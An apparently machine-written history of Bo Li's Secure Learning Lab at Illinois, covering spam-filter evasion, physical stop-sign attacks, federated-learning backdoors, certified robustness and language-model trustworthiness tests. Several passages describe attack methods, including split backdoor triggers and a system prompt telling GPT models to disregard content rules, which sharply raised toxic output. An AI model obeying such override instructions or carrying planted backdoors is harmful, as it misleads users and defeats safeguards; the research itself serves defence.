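# Bo Li's Secure Learning Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign: Origins and History

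## How the lab began: Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Illinois

The Secure Learning Lab is a computer science research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Bo Li has led it since she joined the university's faculty in 2018. The lab is also called SL2 and AI Secure, and its members publish code under the latter name. They study how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail and how to build systems that withstand such attacks. Li says the lab's long-term goal is to make these systems "robust, private, and generalizable with guarantees".

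Researchers call this field adversarial machine learning. It starts from a weakness in machine learning, which normally relies on new data resembling the data used for training. That is safe enough for many tasks, such as recognising birds, whose plumage doesn't change in response to the program. But spammers adapt to spam filters. To build a filter, an engineer collects messages that people have already labelled as spam or ordinary mail, and an algorithm works out which words distinguish the two. Spammers then change their wording in response.

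In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, for example by rewording a spam message until it gets past a filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which the model learns. A spammer who managed to label hundreds of spam messages as ordinary mail, for instance, would teach the filter to let similar ones pass. Engineers usually deal with evasion by retraining the filter on fresh examples. This is slow and expensive because somebody has to label the examples, and using outside labellers gives attackers another chance to poison the data.

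Whether a defence works depends on the attacker, so researchers begin with a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A spammer who can only send messages and see which ones arrive (a black-box attacker) is weaker than one who has a copy of the filter (a white-box attacker).

### Spam filters at Vanderbilt

Li took up the problem as a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University, working with Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, a computer scientist who models security as a game between attackers and defenders. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik argued that dropping weak features from a spam filter lets spammers evade it by using the dropped words, although practitioners generally think that dropping such features makes a classifier more robust. A spam filter treats a message as a list of features, typically one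 for each word in its vocabulary. Designers shorten the list because most words reveal little about whether a message is spam, and a filter that weighs thousands of them can end up fitting chance patterns in its training data.

For example, suppose "money" appears in 30 of every 100 spam messages and 5 of every 100 ordinary ones, while "cash" appears in 8 and 2. A designer who ranks words by the gap between the two frequencies keeps "money" (a gap of 25) and drops "cash" (a gap of 6). The resulting filter weights "money" heavily and ignores "cash". A spammer can then change "send money" to "send cash", which removes the heavily weighted word without changing the meaning. If the designer had kept both words, the swap would have helped the spammer much less.

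Li and Vorobeychik call the trick feature cross-substitution. It covers misspellings as well as synonyms, and similar substitutions are possible outside e-mail. On a Unix computer, for example, more than one command can copy a file, so a malicious-script detector that recognizes only one of them is easy to evade.

They modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The defender commits to a classifier. Each spammer starts with an ideal message, the one they would send if there were no filter, and looks for the closest variation that the classifier will pass, because changing the message makes it less useful to them. The spammer can make only a limited number of queries, since each one means sending a real batch of mail, and can change the message only up to a set limit. If even the closest passing variation exceeds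 that limit, the spammer sends the ideal message anyway. The defender's score is the classifier's error rate on mail that the spammers have already rewritten.

Earlier models, following the computer scientists Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, measured the distance by adding up changes feature by feature:

cost = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is 1 if the ideal message contains word i and 0 if not, x′ᵢ is the same for the altered message, and aᵢ is the word's importance to the spammer. Replacing "money" with "cash" changes two entries, so the formula gives 2 if both weights are 1. Li and Vorobeychik instead grouped words into classes of acceptable substitutes, and their formula gives 0 for a swap within a class. A spammer limited to a total of 5 can make two such swaps under the old formula and any number under the new one. A defender who relies on the old formula will therefore underestimate how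 often evasion is worthwhile for the spammer.

To see the effect of using fewer features, they trained four kinds of classifier on e-mail from the energy company Enron, the Ling-spam e-mail collection, and a set of internet advertisements. For Enron, they kept from 5 to 1,000 of 3,000 candidate features and let a simulated spammer attack each filter. When spam made up a large share of the mail, evasion could account for most of the errors. The number of features that gave the lowest error also tended to be higher when the spammer attacked.

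An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, questioned the last finding. The reviewer could see no such shift in most of the plots and wondered whether the trade-off was real. Li and Vorobeychik replied that the error curves often have a flat stretch, in which case they choose the smallest number of features that reaches the minimum. They added that they were claiming only that the effect exists and often matters, not that it is universal. The paper's talk of the "perils" of feature reduction suggests a stronger claim. The mechanism itself was less controversial, and another reviewer thought it obvious that the fewer words a filter keeps, the more likely it is that some discarded word can stand in for a kept one.

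Li and Vorobeychik proposed a quick defence and a more ambitious one. The quick defence replaces single words with whole classes of substitutes, so that the filter has one feature for "money, cash or anything close". The ambitious defence searches for the classifier that will do best after the spammers have replied to it. It chooses the classifier's weights, w, to minimise

α · (loss on ordinary mail) + (1 − α) · (loss on spam after the spammers' reply to w) + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

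The loss grows as the classifier puts a message further on the wrong side of the line between spam and real mail. A designer sets α, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much worse it is to block a real message than to let spam through. The λ term penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of weak features to zero. The formula therefore drops a word from the list only when doing so lowers the penalty by more than the extra evasion raises the loss. The formula is hard to solve because the spammers' reply depends on w, which the designer is trying to find.

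The number of constraints in the full problem doubles with every added feature. Li and Vorobeychik made the problem smaller by sorting the spam into 100 clusters and choosing one spammer to represent each cluster. A program then finds the best classifier against a few random attacks, computes how each representative spammer would evade that classifier, adds those evasions to the problem and solves it again. It repeats these steps until it finds no new attacks.

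They compared both defences with an ordinary classifier and two versions of an earlier game-theoretic method. The quick defence often beat both versions on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where even the ordinary classifier made few errors. The ambitious defence clearly outperformed every alternative on all three collections. It also kept more features as the researchers gave the spammer more queries, which arguably supports their view of short word lists better than the plots the reviewer disputed.

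In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) acknowledged that the 2014 method could handle only 10 to 30 features, far too few for a practical filter. Their simpler replacement trains any standard classifier, generates the messages that would evade it, adds them to the training data labeled as spam, and repeats until the simulated attacker produces no new messages, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron mail with 30 features, it did nearly as well as the 2014 method in much less time, and it also ran with 2,000 features.

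Li and colleagues also proved that once the process stops, the loss on the enlarged training set is an upper bound on the lowest loss a classifier of that type could achieve against the modelled attacker. The proof assumes that the simulated attacker finds the best available evasions, so it does not cover a real spammer who finds better ones. Certified robustness, a guarantee against every alteration within a stated limit, became a main subject of the lab after 2018.

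Li finished her doctorate in 2016. Her dissertation, *Secure learning in adversarial environments*, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy, and treats each contest between attacker and defender as a game. Li wrote that traditional methods assume the data stay the same in kind, and that attackers deliberately violate this assumption. She proposed the term "secure learning" for techniques that remain secure against sophisticated adversaries who manipulate the data.

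### The altered stop sign

In an undated talk notice, the University of Maryland introduced Li as a postdoctoral research fellow at the University of Michigan. She presumably held that post straight after her doctorate, because the University of Chicago places her at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 and 2018. At Berkeley she worked with Dawn Song, a computer security researcher with whom she later co-founded the company Virtue AI. Amazon Science's profile *Finding — and preventing — vulnerabilities in machine learning models* mistakenly places her doctorate at Berkeley. Vanderbilt holds the dissertation, and *Bo Li 0026*, her entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists the degree as Vanderbilt, 2016.

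By 2017 much of the field had moved from studying spam to studying images. Researchers had shown that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. In most of these attacks, the attacker edited the image file directly. An attacker targeting a car has no such access and must alter an object on the street. The car's camera then records that object from changing distances and angles, against a background the attacker does not control. The camera may not detect very faint changes, and a printer used to make them cannot reproduce every colour.

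Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to overcome these obstacles using a road sign. Kevin Eykholt of Michigan and Ivan Evtimov of the University of Washington were joint lead authors in a team of nine. Li and Song were the two from Berkeley, and the others worked at Michigan, Washington, Samsung Research America and Stony Brook University. In their threat model, the attacker can stick things on a sign but cannot touch the car, and has full access to the program that classifies signs. The team justified this white-box access by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of the classifier from a vehicle, and that defenders should prepare for a strong opponent.

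Their algorithm looks for a single pattern of colour changes, δ, that works in many photographs at once. It minimises

λ · size(M·δ) + NPS + average of J( f(x + T(M·δ)), target )

The average is over photographs x of the sign, taken from various distances and angles and in different lighting, and copies that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. J measures how far the classifier's answer, f, is from the one the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". T rotates and scales the pattern to fit each photograph. M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that confines the changes to chosen patches of the sign, and the λ term keeps the changes small. NPS, the non-printability score, is zero when a printer can reproduce every colour in the pattern and rises when it cannot.

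The choice of patches mattered. The researchers first searched over the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes, to see where the changes gathered. They then placed a mask over those weak spots and searched again. For the sticker attacks, they shaped the mask like graffiti or street art, reasoning that people are used to vandalised signs and ignore them.

The researchers built two classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN recognises 17 common American signs and was 91% accurate on its test images. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and it was 95.7% accurate. In the laboratory test they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. They counted a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen and had classified the unaltered sign correctly from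 the same position. For the road test they fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove past at up to 20 miles an hour, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame.

| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with subtle changes | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that imitate graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | no result given |
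| Black and white abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers made for the second classifier | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

GTSRB-CNN misclassified the sign as "Speed Limit 80". Some of the attacks succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees off centre, LISA-CNN gave the sign with abstract stickers a confidence of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". The method also worked on household objects against Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. Inception-v3 classified a microwave with one sticker as a phone in nine of ten photographs.

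All these figures describe classifiers, programs that receive a picture of one sign and name it. A car's vision system must first find the sign in the scene, using a program called a detector. Eykholt and colleagues did that step themselves by cropping every image by hand. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the abstract stickers produced the wrong answer they had chosen 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and any wrong answer at least 90% of the time on both. They put detectors outside the scope of the paper.

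A rival group addressed this gap in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). It ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the altered signs, and neither was fooled. The group saw no evidence at the time that any physical pattern could fool a detector across the full range of scales, angles and lighting. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), members of the stop-sign team agreed that the original alterations were insufficient and extended the algorithm. The new posters and stickers could make a detector miss a real stop sign, and other stickers could make it report one that was not there.

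*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes a more practical objection. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes far less effort and no knowledge of neural networks. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car must cope with missing ones anyway. This is a strong argument against treating stickers as a pressing danger on the road. It is a much weaker argument against the sticker paper's conclusion that engineers should not count on distance, angle and other physical noise to protect a vision system from attack.

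Popular accounts have gone beyond what the experiment tested. Innovators Under 35's *Bo Li* (2020), the profile that accompanied an award from *MIT Technology Review*, says that an approaching autonomous vehicle's vision system would misread the sign, but the 2017 team did not test any vehicle's vision system. Li has valued the work partly for its effect on public opinion, telling Hu in *How a Chinese scientist in the US is helping defend AI systems* that it "made the public realise how important security is for artificial intelligence". She has also sounded a little rueful about the attention. "Somehow people are more excited about attacks," she told Amazon Science, when much of her work was already on defence.

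In 2019 the sign went on display at the Science Museum in London, in an exhibition called "Driverless: Who is in control?" that the UW Tech Policy Lab's *In London?* (2019) listed as running through October 2020. The UW Security and Privacy Lab's *In London?* (2019) calls it the "UW Stop Sign", while the Science Museum Group's *US Stop Sign with adversarial examples* credits Washington, Michigan, Berkeley and Stony Brook together. Li describes the sign as part of the museum's permanent collection. The museum has catalogued it as object L2019-494, but the entry does not show whether the museum will keep it permanently.

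### Illinois and the lab's name

Li joined the Illinois computer science faculty in 2018, according to the Illinois News Bureau's *Bo Li named 2022 Sloan Research Fellow* (2022). Neither she nor the university seems to have announced the founding of a lab, so 2018 is best understood as the year she could begin building one.

The lab's founding is harder to trace than its name, which probably comes from Li's dissertation, *Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments*, although her own page does not explain it. While still at Berkeley, she gave a workshop talk titled *Secure Learning in Adversarial Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and in April 2019, by then at Illinois, she reused the dissertation's title for a lecture in Chicago. Her biography in the University of Chicago's notice for that lecture mentions no lab, and neither does the one in MIT Technology Review's *Bo Li*, from 2020. A very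 similar biography in DistributedML (2021), for a workshop on distributed machine learning, adds that Li "leads the Secure learning lab (SL2) at UIUC". The name was in public use by then and may well be older. The other name appears beside it on Hugging Face's *Secure Learning Lab* page, where the group shares data under the account "ai-secure".

Li was already using a broader label in her teaching. Her spring 2020 course at Illinois, *CS 498*, was titled "Trustworthy Machine Learning". It covered evasion-robust classification, adversarial retraining and physical attacks, all of which she had worked on at Vanderbilt and Berkeley. The syllabus also included a session on randomized smoothing, a way of proving that a classifier's answer will hold when somebody tampers with the input.

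## Attacks and provable defences, 2018 to 2023

At Illinois, Li and her students kept looking for ways to make learning systems fail, and also began trying to prove that some systems would not fail within stated limits. One of their early attacks, on federated learning, is still a standard test for defences.

### A backdoor planted in pieces

Federated learning lets many parties train one model without pooling their data. Phones can use it to train a model that predicts the next word a person will type. A central server sends the current model to a group of participants, who each train it further on their own data and send back only the changes to the model. The server averages those changes into a new version and starts another round. This keeps the participants' data private, but it also prevents the server from checking what anyone trained on.

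A malicious participant can use this blind spot to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image. Earlier attacks gave every attacker the same complete trigger. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) examined attacks in which several attackers cooperate and each trains on only one part of the trigger. Chulin Xie was then at Zhejiang University in China, and Li was the only one of the four authors from Illinois.

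The shared model learned to respond to the complete trigger though no participant had trained on it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the split backdoor still worked 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for a single attacker using the whole trigger. It also got past two defences designed to stop malicious updates from distorting the average. Xie and colleagues concluded that splitting the trigger made a backdoor more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect.

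Six years later, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, showed that this comparison had mixed up the effect of splitting the trigger with the effect of adding attackers. Xie and colleagues had matched the number of altered pixels in the two attacks, but the split attack used several attackers and the ordinary attack used one. Lian and colleagues added the missing comparison, in which the same number of attackers all use the complete trigger, and trained 875 federated models to separate the two effects. Adding attackers raised the success rate every time, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger had a much smaller effect and sometimes weakened the attack.

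The 2020 paper was right that cooperating attackers are dangerous, but its explanation was mostly wrong. Lian and colleagues found that models trained on pieces of the trigger often respond to a single piece. They checked 15 papers that used the attack as a benchmark, and none had tested for this. A defence that stops the complete trigger may therefore leave part of the backdoor working.

### Proof by majority vote

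Most defences of the period were empirical, meaning that their designers reported that known attacks failed against them. Other researchers then often found an attack that succeeded. A certified defence is meant to end this cycle, because its proof also covers undiscovered attacks within the stated limit.

One approach is to analyse the network's arithmetic. An exact verification program either proves that no alteration within the limit changes the answer or reports that one does. Li's group also worked on verification, and she lists first prize in the 2022 neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP, among the group's results. But exact checking is slow. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), nobody had yet made it work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, which is too few for a demanding task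 such as ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object.

Cohen and colleagues, who were not members of Li's lab, improved a method that avoids looking inside the network at all. It makes thousands of copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The network classifies all the copies, and the most common answer wins. If the winner's share of the vote is pA and the runner-up's is pB, no alteration smaller than R can change the result:

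R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the vote into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, the winner gets 90% of the vote and the runner-up gets 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. To measure an alteration, one squares the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds up the squares and takes the square root. An attacker limited to an alteration of 0.64 could change 100 pixel values by about 6% of the full range each.

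The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the clouds mostly overlap and most of the votes stay the same. With two possible answers, an alteration of size d can reduce the winner's share from pA to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, an alteration of 0.3 could cut the winner's share from 90% to about 75%, and one of 0.64 could cut it to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

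In practice nobody knows the exact shares, so a program estimates them from a sample. This leaves a small chance that a certificate is wrong, which the lab generally set at 0.1% in its experiments.

A more serious drawback is that stronger noise makes images harder to recognise, though it can give a larger radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that got 67% of unaltered images right. At a radius of 3.0 they certified only 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. Li later said her group had eased this trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

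### Rotation, scaling and blur

A limit on pixel changes doesn't describe many ordinary changes to an image well. Rotating a photograph of a car by ten degrees alters the pixels by far more than any radius that smoothing can certify, although a person still sees the same car. *TSS* (Linyi Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) extended smoothing to such changes. Linyi Li, one of Bo Li's doctoral students, led the work jointly with Maurice Weber of ETH Zürich, and the paper appeared at a computer security conference in 2021. In their threat model, the attacker picks a transformation, such as rotation, and any setting within a stated range, such as 30 degrees either way.

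For blur, the team added noise to the amount of blur instead of to the pixels. The network classifies copies of the image blurred by random amounts, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. Blurring an image twice has the same effect as blurring it once by a larger amount, so an attacker who blurs the image first only shifts the random amounts upwards. The overlap argument then works as before, with the amount of blur in place of the pixel change. The same idea covers changes in brightness and contrast, and shifts of the whole image. The best noise depends on the transformation. For blur, which an attacker can add but not remove, the team got larger guarantees from noise that is never negative than from the usual bell curve.

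Rotation breaks this scheme because rotating an image by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same picture as rotating it once by 30. After each turn the computer has to estimate colours for points that fall between the original pixels, and the errors build up. The team therefore returned to pixel noise and added a step:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles within the range.
2. Use ordinary smoothing to find the certified radius of each rotated copy.
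3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the image at any angle in between can differ from the nearest copy.
4. If that limit is smaller than the smallest radius, certify the whole range.

Scaling works the same way. The third step is the hard part because there are infinitely many angles in between. The team solved it by calculating the fastest the pixels can change as the image turns.

The team tested 500 ImageNet images. The undefended network classified 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly. In the table, "certified" is the share of images that the system both classified correctly and proved safe throughout the range. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attacks the team tried.

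| Change to the image | Range | Certified | TSS under attack | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Linyi Li and colleagues presented these as the first rigorous guarantees of their kind on standard ImageNet, and the benefit for blur and brightness is obvious. In the last two rows, the defended system did about as well as an undefended network under rotation and clearly worse under scaling. Using TSS against scaling would have given a proof for about a quarter of the images but more mistakes overall. The proof still has some value, because a better attack could lower the undefended network's score but, apart from the small statistical risk, could not push the TSS score below 26.4%.

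### Rules about the world

Both kinds of smoothing treat the network as a function that maps pixels to labels. Li thought that people resist these attacks because they draw on knowledge beyond this mapping. She made this argument to the university's computer science department in *NSF CAREER Award Positions Bo Li to Provide a More Secure Framework* (Seidlitz, 2021). The US National Science Foundation award was worth $500,000 over five years from June 2021. One of its three aims was to build human knowledge and inference into machine learning. Li planned to use part of the money to hire two more doctoral students.

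In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) combined a road-sign classifier with simpler detectors for features such as shape, colour and content. They connected the classifier and detectors with logical rules, such as the rule that a stop sign must be an octagon. The system learns a weight for each rule from examples and chooses the answer that agrees best with the classifier and the rules together.

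Suppose the classifier has a weight of 2 and two rules each have a weight of 3: "a sign that reads STOP is a stop sign" and "a stop sign is an octagon". Stickers fool the classifier into rejecting a real stop sign, but the other detectors still find the word and the shape. The answer "stop sign" satisfies both rules and scores 6. The answer "not a stop sign" matches the classifier's output and satisfies the octagon rule, which only restricts stop signs, so it scores 5. The system converts the scores into probabilities and gives "stop sign" about 73%. The octagon rule helps in the opposite case, when an attacker makes the classifier label a speed limit sign as a stop sign. The answer "stop sign" then violates the octagon rule, and "not a stop sign" wins by 6 to 5.

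The team tested the system on physically altered stop signs like those from Li's Berkeley work. The classifier alone identified 5% of them correctly, and the full system 87.5%. Both recognised every unaltered sign. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a set of only about 40 images. In a larger test, an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The full system raised accuracy under attack from 43.1% to 71.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 98.3%. Adversarial training, the usual defence, retrains the classifier on attacked images, much as Li had done with spam. The version trained against the strongest attacks did worse than the full system on both measures, scoring 65.6% under attack and 74.7% on clean images.

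However, the attacks that used full access to the system's workings targeted only the main classifier. The team also reported gains against attacks built on an imitation of the whole system, but an attacker who knew about the octagon detector would presumably try to fool it directly. Gürel and colleagues also proved that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of detectors grows, provided that each is, in a certain sense, more often right than wrong and that they make their mistakes independently. But the mistakes would not be independent if one sticker both covered the lettering and disguised the outline.

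Certifying the whole system, including its rules, closes part of this gap because the guarantee then covers any small pixel change, including changes aimed at the detectors. The obstacle was the amount of computation required. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) analysed how detector errors affect the final answer, but it assumed that a program could calculate the exact probabilities, a task that generally grows exponentially with the number of connected predictions. In *CARE* (2022), Jiawei Zhang, Linyi Li and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a second neural network that learns to approximate it. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rules, and they could apply randomized smoothing to the whole system.

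Their main test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal. One network classified the animal, 85 others checked for attributes such as fur or spots, and 28 more checked for broader groups such as big cats. The researchers connected the networks with 1,590 rules, such as "a raccoon is furry". At a radius of 2.0, the system certified 61.8% of the images, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method.

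These experiments fairly test Li's claim, in *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI* (Seidlitz, 2023), that combining learning with reasoning helps to mitigate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When the researchers raised the noise from 0.25 to 1.0, ordinary smoothing's accuracy on unaltered animal photographs fell from 84.0% to 59.6%, while CARE's fell from 96.6% to 87.0%. The trade-off remained, but CARE lost about 10 points instead of 24. Extra training labels do not seem to explain the difference, because a network that learned the same attributes without the rules certified only 34.0% at a radius of 2.0.

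The claim is strongest where the rules are plentiful and reliable. In the animal collection, every species has a fixed list of attributes, so dozens of detectors can outweigh one that fails. On German road signs, the rules raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4 only from 83.3% to 84.4%. Gürel and colleagues conceded that each application needs its own experts to write the rules and that there is probably no universal recipe.

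### What the guarantees cover

All these certificates are limited to the kind of attacker they were designed for. TSS can certify a sign against rotation, for example, but not against a sticker. Amazon Science overlooked this when it wrote that TSS could certify a model against "arbitrary attacks". Li was more careful, telling Seidlitz in 2023 that making a system trustworthy against any arbitrary attack is "almost impossible", so researchers have to state the threat model precisely and then prove what they can within it.

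This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete security, but it is less helpful on whether real attackers stay within the stated limits. Li has also not always kept to it. In the same article, she said that guarantees from the ACTION Institute, a new AI and cybersecurity centre funded by the National Science Foundation and led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, would hold against "unforeseen attacks, as well". A proof can cover an unforeseen attack only if the attack falls within the threat model.

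DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on deceptive attacks called GARD. In its $1 million GARD project, the lab's stated goal was again to define the threat model. One team attacked a system and another defended it, without a leaderboard. Amazon also gave the lab two research awards. According to Amazon's listing, the 2019 award was for trustworthy machine learning services, including "Knowledge Enhanced Logic Inference", and the 2020 award was for evaluating models for robustness, fairness and privacy. The 2020 award helped to pay for TSS.

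Certified robustness has since advanced more as a research subject than as a security tool. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argued that significant problems remain before anyone can deploy it meaningfully. They warned that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect too much. That worry is justified because a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer may be wrong. For example, smoothing will certify the label "dog" for a picture of a wolf if the network confidently makes that mistake.

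The amount of computation required is another problem. For rotation, TSS could need 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles, or more than five million runs of the network for one small image, although the team's software usually stopped much earlier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes for the usual certificates that need less computation, while noting that randomized smoothing still seems to scale better to large models and datasets than the alternatives. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a direct calculation. This made certification nearly ten times faster and certified more images than standard smoothing on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the three image collections that Linyi Li and colleagues had used for TSS.

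## The turn to language models and agents

The lab turned to language models while its members were still certifying image classifiers. In November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Li and Boxin Wang, a member of the lab, published a test of how well such models perform on altered text. Their co-authors were Chejian Xu of Zhejiang University and five researchers at Microsoft.

### Altered sentences

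In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tasks on which models had begun to outscore people. The five tasks were judging whether a review is positive, spotting duplicate questions, and three that involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another or answers it. Some attacks changed single words, using synonyms or misspellings such as "fo01ish". Others rearranged the grammar or added irrelevant text. In one case, adding a random web address after a question about the population of the Dutch Republic made three models wrongly accept that a sentence contained the answer.

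If an attack program turns "a good film" into "a bad film", a model is right to change its answer. The team therefore filtered the machine-generated attacks. They aimed each attack at one of three models and kept it only if it also fooled the other two. They also threw out word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five paid annotators then judged each remaining attack, and the team kept it only if at least four of them gave the original answer.

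The finished test had 4,978 items, including some that people had written. A model called ELECTRA averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks but 41.7 on this test. DeBERTa, which scored highest on the new test, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. The team had selected the attacks for their success against two models, BERT and RoBERTa, so the low scores for those two were partly a result of the selection. But ELECTRA did even worse than RoBERTa, which suggests that the models shared the weakness.

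Wang and colleagues also reported that around 90% of the generated attacks were invalid because they changed the meaning or misled people too. On the reviews, the attacks fooled the models 63% of the time before filtering and 6% afterwards. But "invalid" is too strong for much of what the team discarded. By their breakdown, the automatic filters removed 60 to 80% of the examples, some only because they had fooled one model and not the others. Of the rest, 30 to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20 to 30% because the right answer had changed. At the midpoints of these ranges, the filters would remove 700 of every 1,000 generated sentences and the annotators another 180. The annotators therefore rejected about 60% of what they saw, still enough to make unchecked success rates unreliable.

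### Eight kinds of trustworthiness

By 2023 people were proposing to use OpenAI's GPT models in healthcare and finance, where the models could fail in many ways besides falling for a trick sentence. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 from eight perspectives. Its 19 authors included Li, Dawn Song and Chulin Xie, who had led the work on split backdoors. It won an outstanding paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023.

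In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), Li called it the first comprehensive platform for evaluating the trustworthiness of language models. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, calls it "one of the first."

The table gives overall scores out of 100, where higher is better. The scores are for the March 2023 versions, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

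| Perspective | What a good score requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Avoiding rude or hateful text | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotype bias | Not agreeing with stereotypes | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | Answering correctly when an attacker has altered the text | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unfamiliar styles and recent events | 73.6 | 87.6 |
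| Robustness to adversarial demonstrations | Resisting misleading examples in the prompt | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | Not revealing personal information | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | Recognising immoral actions | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | Making similar predictions for different groups | 77.6 | 63.7 |

To score toxicity, the researchers gave a model the opening of a sentence and had it write 25 continuations. Perspective API, an automatic detector of toxic language, rated each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers took the highest rating for each opening, averaged these ratings across a set of openings, and subtracted the average from 1. They used four sets: one harmless, one toxic, and two that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated to provoke toxic replies. They ran each set under two system prompts, which are instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message.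 One was ordinary, and the other told the model to disregard its content rules.

GPT-4 scored 89, 62, 76 and 76 under the ordinary instruction, and 9, 6, 6 and 5 under the hostile one. These eight scores average 41. GPT-3.5 averaged 47, mainly because it scored slightly higher under the hostile instruction, between 14 and 24.

GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on six of the eight perspectives. (In one passage Wang and colleagues credit GPT-4 with the best result on adversarial demonstrations, but GPT-3.5 did better in their own figures.) With ordinary prompts, however, GPT-4 did at least as well as GPT-3.5 on the toxicity and stereotype tests. Given an ordinary instruction and a harmless opening, it produced at least one toxic continuation for only 0.3% of openings, against 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and about 30% for the older GPT-3 models. Under the hostile instruction, the figure was 100% for GPT-4 and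 99% for GPT-3.5. On the stereotype test, both models scored 99 with an ordinary prompt, but when the prompt told them to be biased, GPT-3.5 fell to 64 and GPT-4 to 40.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. The results on adversarial demonstrations fit this explanation. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on two of the three parts and lost only on backdoors, where it scored 51 to GPT-3.5's 78. The researchers planted these backdoors by putting examples containing the trigger into the prompt, so they didn't need to corrupt any training data. On privacy, GPT-4 was better at protecting personal details from earlier in a conversation but revealed more e-mail addresses from the Enron collection, which Li had once used to train spam filters.

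Four of the six open models in the comparison, including Meta's Llama 2, scored 100 for fairness, but that score measures only whether predictions differ between groups. A model that gives everybody the same answer therefore gets full marks. The researchers acknowledged that a higher fairness score also indicates weaker predictions.

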